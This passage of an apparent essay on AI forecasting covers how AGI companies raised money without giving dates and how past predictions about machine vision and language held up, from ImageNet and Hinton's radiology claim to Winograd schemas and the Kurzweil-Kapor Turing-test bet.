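Vicarious was a flexible-purpose corporation, a form that California introduced in 2012 and later renamed the social-purpose corporation. Directors of such a company can pursue a stated social purpose as well as profit. Phoenix told Knowledge at Wharton that Vicarious was "still a for-profit company", though ZDNet wrote that it wasn't registered as one. He said he chose the form so that the board and shareholders would hold the company to its aim of spreading the benefits of AI widely.

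The form may also have made a slow project easier to defend, because shareholders would find it harder to argue in court that the directors owed them quick profits. But it did nothing to make anyone invest in the next round, and for a company without sales, failing to raise money is a bigger danger than a shareholder lawsuit.

OpenAI went further in 2015 by starting as a non-profit. Donors don't expect a financial return, so they have none to discount for delay, though they may still care whether their money does any good in time. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project granted OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky had estimated the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% the year before, and that rough probability was enough for him to act on.

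OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations in total. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit, as Neuron Makers' *The Schism* recounts. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

A cap on the payoff limits how long it makes sense to wait for it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a certain return of 100 times is worth more than the original stake if it arrives within 46 years. If the chance of success is one in ten, the limit falls to 23 years. An investor who thought AGI was probably 50 years away had no financial reason to invest, unless OpenAI could earn money from something else first.

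OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", partly because it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. The value of any return was therefore uncertain, as well as its timing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in 2019 that he had no idea how the company would make revenue, and that the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that summer.

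OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, still under the non-profit's control. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that Microsoft, which had by then invested $13 billion, valued its 27% stake at $135 billion. On paper, Microsoft had made about ten times its money without AGI arriving. Shareholders can profit before T if other people become more optimistic about V or T, or if the research leads to a product like ChatGPT along the way.

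### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind's investors didn't have to wait for AGI either. Founded in London in 2010, the company had not released a product when Google bought it in January 2014 for more than $500 million, according to two people with knowledge of the deal. Founders Fund had backed both DeepMind and Vicarious, whose founders briefly discussed forming a single company in 2010.

DeepMind's sale to Google after four years fell well within the life of a venture fund. Google could also wait longer for results than a fund could, because it could pay for research out of its advertising profits and had no deadline for returning the money. It might also use DeepMind's work to improve its search results. DeepMind gave up its independence in exchange, though it made the sale conditional on Google setting up an internal ethics board.

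The price is very weak evidence of when Google expected AGI. If Google thought AGI would be worth $1 trillion to it and was equally likely to take 10 or 30 years, $500 million would be a fair price for about a one in 400 chance of success, before counting research costs. A much shorter wait with a smaller chance of success would justify the same price. Google might also have paid it without believing in AGI at all, just to hire a team that Facebook was reportedly interested in too.

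### OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, neither company had to forecast the year of AGI, because their contract referred to the event instead of a date. Microsoft received rights to use OpenAI's technology, but only what came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

Unlike an investor who would own AGI, Microsoft benefited if AGI came late, because its licence would end when AGI arrived. At a 10% discount rate, a fixed annual income lasting until AGI would be worth 8.6 years' payments if AGI were certain to take 20 years, and 7.9 if it were equally likely to take 10 or 30. Uncertainty about the date therefore slightly lowers the value of such a licence, although it raises the value of owning AGI.

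OpenAI and Microsoft had avoided arguing about the date of AGI, but they still had to agree on what it was. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying that it had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between them had defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that definition more easily than one based on whether a system can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with intelligence. A very popular chatbot might meet it, while competition might push prices too low for a machine as able as any person to do so.

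The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, a decision that had previously been OpenAI's. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, while OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that those payments run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Seven years after first tying their terms to the arrival of AGI, without a date, the companies had mostly replaced that condition with fixed dates.

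That is some evidence that investors dislike open-ended terms once a lot of money depends on them. But the unclear meaning of AGI seems to have been as much of a problem as its unknown timing. A contract that ended when a computer first beat the world Go champion would also have had no fixed date, but it would have been much easier to tell when it had ended.

### Whether silence put investors off

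Vicarious, DeepMind and OpenAI all raised a great deal of money without giving a firm date for human-level AI, so it was possible to get funding without one. But we know about these companies largely because they succeeded, which makes them a badly biased sample. Many other founders who gave no date could have failed to raise anything. To measure how refusing to give a date affected fundraising, we would need to know how many founders asked for money, with and without dates, and how many in each group got it. People who fail to raise money seldom leave a public record of what they told investors.

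The closest thing to evidence that investors were deterred is a remark by Phoenix in a 2012 TechCrunch article, reproduced in the forum post *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*. He felt lucky to have found investors who shared his vision of using AI to "help humanity thrive", and said this was "very different from the language that a lot of other investors speak". He also had better access to investors than most founders. He had been entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund before starting Vicarious, so the firm already knew him when it became one of his first backers.

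It isn't clear that the missing date put the other investors off. They may have disliked the long wait, the lack of a product, or the talk of helping humanity. A founder who said "exactly 20 years" would have had the same problems and, by the calculations above, would have offered a worse investment than one who said "10 or 30".

OpenAI allows a slightly better comparison because its founders refused to give a date in both 2015 and 2019. When it relied on donations, it received far less than donors had pledged. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months after OpenAI began to offer a return. This suggests that the lack of a return had been a bigger obstacle than the lack of a date, although other things had also changed by 2019. Musk, one of the main donors, had left the board in 2018, and OpenAI had impressive language models to show.

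Founders can also give investors a reason to start now without saying when they will finish. In Freethink's *Five insights*, Phoenix recalls asking himself whether he was 100 or 500 years too early to build human-level AI. He decided that he wasn't, because computers were getting faster, scientists were learning more about the brain, and data, experienced people and capital were available. These are decent reasons to try, but they could all be true 50 years before human-level AI is possible. The point about capital is also partly circular, because investors provide capital when they believe the time is right. A commenter on the forum post similarly said that the only evidence the company's technology was better than existing methods seemed to be the $15 million it had just raised.

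Founders who gave no date probably had fewer investors to choose from in the early 2010s, but those who knew billionaires willing to invest could still raise money. These cases don't show how many others failed to raise money because they gave no date.

### Short dates and the share offerings of 2026

Critics now often make the opposite complaint, that AI executives give short dates to attract capital. The incentive exists, because at a 10% discount rate, moving a guaranteed payoff from 20 years away to two raises its present value about sixfold, from 13.5% to 82% of the payoff. Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said "powerful AI" better than Nobel Prize winners in several fields was likely within one or two years. Ten months later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering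 in history.

But an incentive to say something isn't evidence that the speaker disbelieves it. In the same statement, Amodei warned that AI might replace half of entry-level office jobs and make biological weapons easier to build. These warnings seem unlikely to reassure shareholders, though they do make the product sound powerful. A proper test of the complaint would compare what executives say in public just before raising money with what they say in private or at other times.

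Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. Including private placements, the sale raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of the proceeds went to the founders for shares they sold.

A company that gives a date in a prospectus takes a legal risk. Investors can sue over misleading statements, and US legal protection for many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's draft prospectus defined the goal instead of giving a date. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, it describes "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and can work for weeks with little or no human help.

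Vicarious's backers had to worry that AI would take too long, and Anthropic warned its investors that it might also come too fast. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". One reason is that the company increasingly uses its models to develop their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a further warning in the filing that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be difficult to detect. In the formula, an early T benefits shareholders only if V is still positive at that time.

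Investors in Anthropic also face the risk of a long wait, in this case for sales to grow. Customers pay Anthropic mostly for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that growth slower than the company expects could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* puts its commitments to chips, data centres and other infrastructure at roughly $900 billion over the coming decades, compared with revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Vicarious could respond to a delay by spending less, but Anthropic has much less freedom to do so because it has already committed to these purchases.

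That revenue also makes Anthropic a poor test of whether investors will pay for AGI without a date, because they can value it as a fast-growing software business and treat AGI as a bonus. But the software business and AGI aren't fully separate. According to the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, who gets there first matters most, and a shareholder who predicted the year correctly could still have invested in a company that lost.

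Anthropic has also protected its founders from impatient shareholders. The founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company sells. That protects a long project more directly than Vicarious's corporate form did, but unhappy investors can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money again.

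OpenAI has told the public less. It filed confidentially for an offering in the first half of 2026, and said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Altman has since ruled out a listing before 2027, citing the need to focus on safety, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Private investors still funded the company in early November, when it reportedly raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had hoped for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had warned private investors about its dependence on Microsoft and the danger of a chip shortage, in a document that CNBC saw and Mint describes. The full list of risks in its share-offering documents will stay confidential until shortly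 before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

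## Human-level vision: what was predicted and what happened

In October 2012, around the time the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest, Karpathy (2012), then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a pessimistic post about machine vision titled *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. He described a photograph of Barack Obama that he found funny, but that also made him sad about the outlook for his field. He gave no year for human-level vision, but described what a machine would have to do.

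### A foot on the scale

The photograph dates from August 2010. According to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, it shows Marvin Nicholson, the President's trip director, weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas while Obama puts his toe on the scale. Most people get the joke within seconds. Karpathy listed what they have to work out first:

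- The people are in a hallway, and some of them are only reflections in three mirrors.
- One of them is Obama, although his face takes up very few pixels.
- A man is standing on a scale, and Obama's foot is on it too.
- A scale measures the force pressing on it, so the man will seem heavier than he is.
- The man is facing away from Obama and doesn't know about the foot.
- He may be unhappy with the reading, because people care about their weight.
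- The people behind him are smiling because they know all this, and a President isn't expected to play such tricks.

Only the first three items are mainly about recognising things. The others require some physics, a guess about what another person can see, and some knowledge of how people feel about their weight. This supports Dileep George's claim that a program that solved vision "in general" would not be narrow AI. But a viewer doesn't need every item to find the picture funny, since Karpathy laughed even though he mistook the locker room for a hallway.

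He suspected that machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world before they could interpret a scene as people do. Researchers instead made most of their progress by training networks on huge collections of pictures and text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers tested Flamingo, a model trained this way, on the photograph. Over a series of questions, it answered that Obama's foot was on the scale and that the scale would therefore show a higher weight.

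That was impressive, but Karpathy's post had been online for ten years by then, with the explanation below the picture. The photograph's official caption also reveals the joke. A model trained on web pages may well have been trained on both, so we can't tell from a correct answer whether it understood the picture or remembered the text. A better test would use an unpublished photograph of a similar joke, such as a child slipping sweets into a stranger's shopping basket.

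Current models can still fail at one of the steps on Karpathy's list, working out where someone is looking. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models about a picture of a little fox whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes look left. All four models answered that the fox was looking at the viewer in each of three tries. Su and colleagues picked this example because all four models failed, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

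### How Karpathy became the human benchmark

The ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses from a fixed list of categories, was a far easier test than the photograph. The organisers wanted a human score for comparison, and Karpathy supplied it.

Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, at about a minute each, with examples of every category on the screen. He got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. A second person, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

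Many of Karpathy's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. The contest included 120 breeds of dog, and over a third of his errors came from confusing closely related categories. He made about another quarter because he had not realised the right category was on the list. A network doesn't have this problem, because it sees hundreds of examples of each category in training. His 5.1% error rate measures how well one careful person learned an unusual list in a short time.

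In February 2015 Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first below Karpathy's. Google reported 4.82% a few days later, and by the end of the year another Microsoft network had reached 3.57%. In 2011 Vicarious had given itself five years to match people at recognising objects. If ImageNet is the test, machines reached human level within that time.

The first two results were too close to Karpathy's to show whether the machines had done better. His 5.1% error rate came from 1,500 images, so his true rate could plausibly be between about 4.0% and 6.2%. Only the 3.57% result is clearly better than his. The Microsoft team warned that its February result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes on common objects.

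The contest ended in 2017, according to slides by ImageNet's organisers, who had wanted to "advance the state of machine perception, not merely reflect it". It did advance machine perception, but how accurately its results reflected the state of the field depends on how well networks that pass the test classify other photographs.

### Chairs on their backs

Photographs on the internet usually show chairs upright and hammers near workbenches. A network can score well by relying on these regularities, and testing it on similar photographs won't reveal this reliance.

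In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a test called ObjectNet to remove this help. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, including chairs lying on their backs and kitchen tools on beds. Of these kinds, 113 also appear in ImageNet, so Barbu's team could test networks trained on ImageNet without retraining them. The networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points.

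Ali Borji objected that the comparison was partly unfair. ObjectNet photographs often contain several objects, and a network may name one that the photographer didn't have in mind. When he cropped the pictures to the intended object, accuracy rose considerably, though it stayed well below the ImageNet level. So the networks did have trouble with unusual angles and backgrounds, but less than the original figures suggested.

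OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, provides a cleaner comparison. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures and compared it with an older network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2% with one guess per picture. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%, a difference that their ImageNet scores did not show.

Although ImageNet measured progress well between 2010 and 2015, it was a poor measure of how far networks were from human sight. People can recognise a chair on its back without having studied pictures of overturned chairs, but the networks that beat Karpathy's ImageNet score in 2015 often couldn't.

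### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a bolder forecast about vision in 2016. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down, and told an audience that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, because it would get much more experience.

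In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that nobody on the stage, including Yoshua Bengio, disagreed. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that machines would do better than radiologists from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hospitals could need more radiologists even if the prediction were right, for example if cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans.

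The prediction has come closest to being fulfilled in narrow tasks such as breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with software. In the software group, the software rated the risk first, and a single radiologist read most of the scans. In results published in 2025, screening with software detected 29% more cancers with almost the same rate of false alarms, and radiologists did 44% less reading.

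But a radiologist still read every scan in both groups. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists do better with software, but Hinton made a different claim. In deployment, too, software has assisted radiologists rather than replaced them. By mid-2025 US regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most check for one condition or a few, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong.

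The advice has held up worse. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, about 55% more than when Hinton spoke, and US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. Gans describes radiologists as "thriving". Hinton's five-year period ended in 2021 and his ten-year period in 2026, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

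In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

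Hinton changed more than the timing of his prediction. In 2016 he described radiology as a profession about to collapse, but by 2025 he expected radiologists to work faster and make fewer mistakes. His explanation that he had meant only image analysis makes much of the prediction defensible. It does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because they also advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

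In a later talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his five years to 15 would put the date at 2031, and tripling the ten years he also allowed for would put it at 2046.

One point in favour of Hinton's advice is that anyone who followed it in 2016 was choosing a career that would start many years later. A doctor who was in college when Hinton spoke wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that Hinton had predicted the job would be obsolete by then. The doctor was still only in the second year of specialist training. People of that age will work from the late 2020s to about 2060, so we can't judge from full hospitals in 2025 whether they chose well. But Hinton said five years, perhaps ten, so he shouldn't get credit if the job becomes obsolete later.

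### Two vision milestones from 2016

Some of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues were visual. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, and each median below is that subset's median date for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

The first is one-shot learning. A system gets a single labelled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, and must recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical person can. In 2016 networks often needed hundreds of examples for each category. The median answer from 32 people was 9.4 years, or late 2025.

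Anyone can now show a general-purpose model one picture of an unfamiliar gadget and ask whether it appears in another, but it is much harder to tell whether the model does this as well as a person. The platypus no longer works as an example, because any model trained on the web has thousands of pictures of them in its training data. A proper test needs objects that can't be in that data, photographed in many settings, and a group of people who take the same test. On current evidence, I think the forecast was roughly right about the technique, but it is still unclear whether models have reached human level.

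The second milestone is to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of the same scene from a very different angle. The survey's example was a walk through a house, filmed along one path and shown along another. The median answer from the 42 respondents to this question was 11.6 years, or about the start of 2028.

Progress has been faster than researchers expected. By 2023, programs could turn a set of photographs or video frames into a three-dimensional model of a room and show it from new positions in real time. This works well for anything the camera recorded from several sides. If the camera never filmed the back of the sofa, the program has to fill it in, and the result may look realistic but be wrong. The question required only a realistic video, so a lenient judge could already count the milestone as reached.

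Two results are weak evidence about the respondents' judgement, but the contrast with Hinton is still useful because respondents could express doubt in the survey, whereas he expressed almost none.

### What machines see in 2026

Current models can read charts and answer college-level questions about pictures better than most adults, but these questions test knowledge as much as sight. So several groups have built tests of things people can do without special knowledge.

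For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of the kind found in children's books. The tasks include following one line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting the blocks in a pile. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. The adults counted every pile of blocks correctly, while no model scored above 20.5% on that task.

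Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children at one school, 20 in each of four age groups. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds and about 20 points worse than the six-year-olds. The other leading models mostly did worse than the three-year-olds. Each puzzle is worth five points, so the comparison with children is rough. But *KidVis* (2026) tested 20 models on ten kinds of simple visual task and also found them well behind children aged six and seven.

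A model that can solve university mathematics can still lose track of a line. Chen and colleagues think this happens because models turn a picture into something like a description and then reason about the description. "The line curves left and then down" is enough until two lines cross, when it no longer settles which one to follow. A person keeps looking at the line itself. This explanation fits the mistakes they show, but they inferred it partly from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

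The gap on BabyVision then shrank remarkably quickly.

| Test | People | Models | Source for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, January 2026 | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | Chen and colleagues |
| BabyVision, answering directly | 94.1% | About 55% (Kimi K3) | *ResVision* (2026) |
| BabyVision, with a method for inspecting the image | 94.1% | 80% to 82% (Kimi K3) | *ResVision* |
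| BabyVision, with the programming language Python | 94.1% | 85.7% (Kimi K3); 90.5% for the best model compared | Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* |
| BLINK, classic problems in computer vision | 95.7% | 84% to 86% directly, 89% to 90% with inspection (Kimi K3, 400 questions) | *ResVision* |

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three scores on the same puzzles, and they are 30 points apart. It scored far higher when it could do more than look once and answer. With Python, a model can write a short program to enlarge part of a picture or measure it. The inspection method in *ResVision* also lets the model return to details while keeping their surroundings in view.

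Whether this counts as human-level vision depends on what we want to know. People trace a maze with a finger and look again when they get lost, so it seems fair to let a model zoom in. It is less clear that a program that calculates a path through the maze is seeing anything. That distinction matters if we want to know whether the model will notice a child behind a parked car, but not if we only want the maze solved.

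Training on similar puzzles could also explain some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues published their puzzles in January and had gathered another 1,400 in the same way for training. A company that trained its model on such puzzles could raise the model's BabyVision score without much improving its vision on other tasks. Moonshot itself reported the highest scores with Python, and it had an interest in the result.

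Su and colleagues published a set of 2,876 questions in November 2026, too late for any of the models they tested to have trained on it. They included a question only if three people, working independently, had all answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored highest, at 65.6%, up from 37.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even that score is generous, because a model got credit if any of its three tries was right.

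The scores varied widely between skills. Astra solved 83.4% of the questions on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% of those on counting. It answered 56, 78 and 121 when asked how many rings in a picture had exactly the same colour as a marked one. The right answer was 106. In another picture, a comic-strip bubble contained "cirto" where a reader would expect "grito", Spanish for "shout". Astra and three other models read "grito" every time. Kimi K3 has a similar weakness. It scored only about 46% on VLMsAreBiased, a test that shows familiar things with a detail changed, such as a well-known logo with an extra stripe.

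Astra's 65.6% is a score on questions chosen to be hard for models, so it doesn't mean that Astra has two-thirds of human sight. Su and colleagues kept only questions that people had answered correctly, then removed those that models found easy. Suppose a model can solve 850 of 1,000 questions that people find simple. If the researchers drop 600 of the ones it solves, it will score 250 out of 400, or 62.5%, although its success rate on the full 1,000 is 85%. Su and colleagues say that their scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday life. They also give no average score for people, so the size of the gap between people and Astra is unknown. They do show that the best model of late 2026 still fails, three times in a row, on about a thousand questions that three ordinary people all got right.

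*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares people and models on the same portraits, some photographs and the rest made by two image generators. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 faces one at a time. In June 2026 the best models did about as well as adults in their twenties and thirties. In July GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better than that group's average.

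The result has the same weakness as Flamingo's success with the Obama photograph. The real portraits come from a public collection that researchers have used for years, so a model might recognise some of them from training instead of spotting the fakes. People also kept one advantage, which was that their confidence was a better guide than a model's to whether they were right.

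## Human-level language: what was predicted and what happened

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of spotting a computer after five minutes of typed conversation. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well models imitate particular people, points out that these figures were a forecast separate from the Turing test. People often mistake them for the test's pass mark. Others later predicted when computers would pass harder tests.

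| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: questioners will be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed, but true by 2024 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2002: a computer will pass a Turing test with two-hour interviews | End of 2029 | Open |
| Todai Robot project, 2011: a program will pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam | 2021 | Missed, but a language model reportedly passed in 2025 |
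| A conference panellist, around 2017: no program will score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas | Two years later | Correct, by less than a year |

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, who told Alexander Kruel that he had no idea when human-level AI would arrive, proposed a test in 2010 that he thought would be harder to cheat than Turing's. It uses pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
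- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and to the suitcase in the second. People see this at once because they know that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. The sentences differ by only one word, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong. A program is given one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so guessing scores 50% on average. People score around 95%. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

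Each schema also had to avoid giveaways. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus "because it was going so fast" would be unsuitable: "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could simply match the words. Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences.

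The only competition took place in 2016. Six programs tried 60 questions about pronouns, taken mostly from published texts because real Winograd schemas were scarce, and the best program got 58% right. On the original collection, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1%, to 2018. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

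The 57.1% score may not have required any common sense. Critics found that 37 of the first 273 sentences contained a giveaway after all. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could guess that "it" is the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. A program that solved only those 37 and guessed on the rest would score about 57%.

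Giveaways of that kind can't explain a score of 90%. But another group of researchers blamed lenient scoring, subtler giveaways and useful hints in the training text. When they corrected for these, existing models scored significantly lower.

The test's designers concluded that a high score did not show common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a program would have to do the same. A program trained on thousands of similar sentences might learn that small things fit into large containers well enough to choose a noun, yet be unable to use that fact to pack a box or follow a story. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that he expected engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the puzzles without getting any closer to understanding.

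Their argument would apply equally to a score of 100%, so it discredits the test rather than any particular program. It dates from 2022 and doesn't settle how much common sense later models have.

### A question about the next two years

Winograd schemas were also the subject of a short-range forecast. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalls a panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years.

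After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, recently in the "50, 60% range", would not reach 80% or 90%, whatever techniques people used.

Yudkowsky doesn't say when the panel took place, but in October 2017 he wrote that the forecast had about a year left. The best score in Kocijan and colleagues' timeline for May 2019 was still 72.5%, so the panellist was right. Yudkowsky mentions a paper with scores of up to 70% within weeks of the panel, presumably on a smaller selection of schemas. The forecast would have been wrong if it had extended to November 2019, so the panellist, an expert who knew the puzzle well and chose it as a safe example, was right by less than a year.

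Yudkowsky took the silence to show that the panellists had no real model of progress behind their confidence about the coming decades. That is plausible, but the story is one man's recollection, and the panellists had another reason to hesitate. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that if they named something too easy, Hassabis would have his company do it. The two who did answer seem to have been right, since no robot was reliably emptying dishwashers by 2019 either. Experts could evidently give a two-year lower bound when pressed.

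### Two exams

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began a project, led by Noriko Arai, to build a program that could pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, or Todai, by 2021. Different teams wrote software for different subjects, and the program took mock versions of the national standardised test that applicants sit first. In 2016 it scored 525 out of 950, which was better than about four in five students who took the same test and good enough for many Japanese universities.

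The program was far from good enough to get into Todai, and in November 2016 the team gave up on the 2021 goal. The program did well in mathematics and world history but badly at reading comprehension, and the team saw no way to fix that with the methods it had. Arai went on to test the reading of Japanese schoolchildren and found that many of them also misread simple textbook sentences. Todai's applicants are far above average, so if "human-level" means the level of the average pupil, the program may have been closer to it than its retirement suggests.

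The reading problem was solved sooner than the team expected. In 2016 the program got about half marks on the written English paper. In 2019 the telephone company NTT, which had worked on the project, reported a score of 185 out of 200 on that year's paper. In 2025 the Japanese company LifePrompt gave Todai's new exam to OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose language model, and reported that it scored above the pass mark for the university's most competitive course. The model's training had ended before anyone wrote the questions, so it can't have memorised the answers. The project's date was wrong by about four years, which is a small error for a ten-year forecast. The team's decision to give up in 2016 was still reasonable, because the model that eventually passed used almost nothing from their program.

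The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, then headed by Oren Etzioni, chose an easier exam. It ran a public contest that ended in February 2016, offering $50,000 to the program that did best on multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The winner scored 59.3%. The leading entries relied mostly on searching text for passages that matched the question and each possible answer.

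In September 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored more than 90% on the same kind of question from New York State's exams, and more than 80% on questions for 17- and 18-year-olds. Aristo did not answer questions that had diagrams or required written answers, so it did not pass the exam that the pupils took. The institute had set no deadline, so there is no forecast to assess. But the rise from 59% to over 90% in less than four years would have surprised people who judged the field by the contest.

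### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which take up several pages because Turing left out so many details.

A committee of three runs the test. Each man or his representative sits on it, and together they choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three people, unknown to the judges, to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each. The candidates may invent a life story. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

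1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the computer has a 36% chance of convincing each judge, independently of the others, it has about a 30% chance of convincing at least two of three in a given trial. If one success in three trials is enough, its chance of meeting this first condition rises to about 65%. The committee could specify the number of passes in the detailed procedures it has to write.

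In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he tried the program, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

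### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

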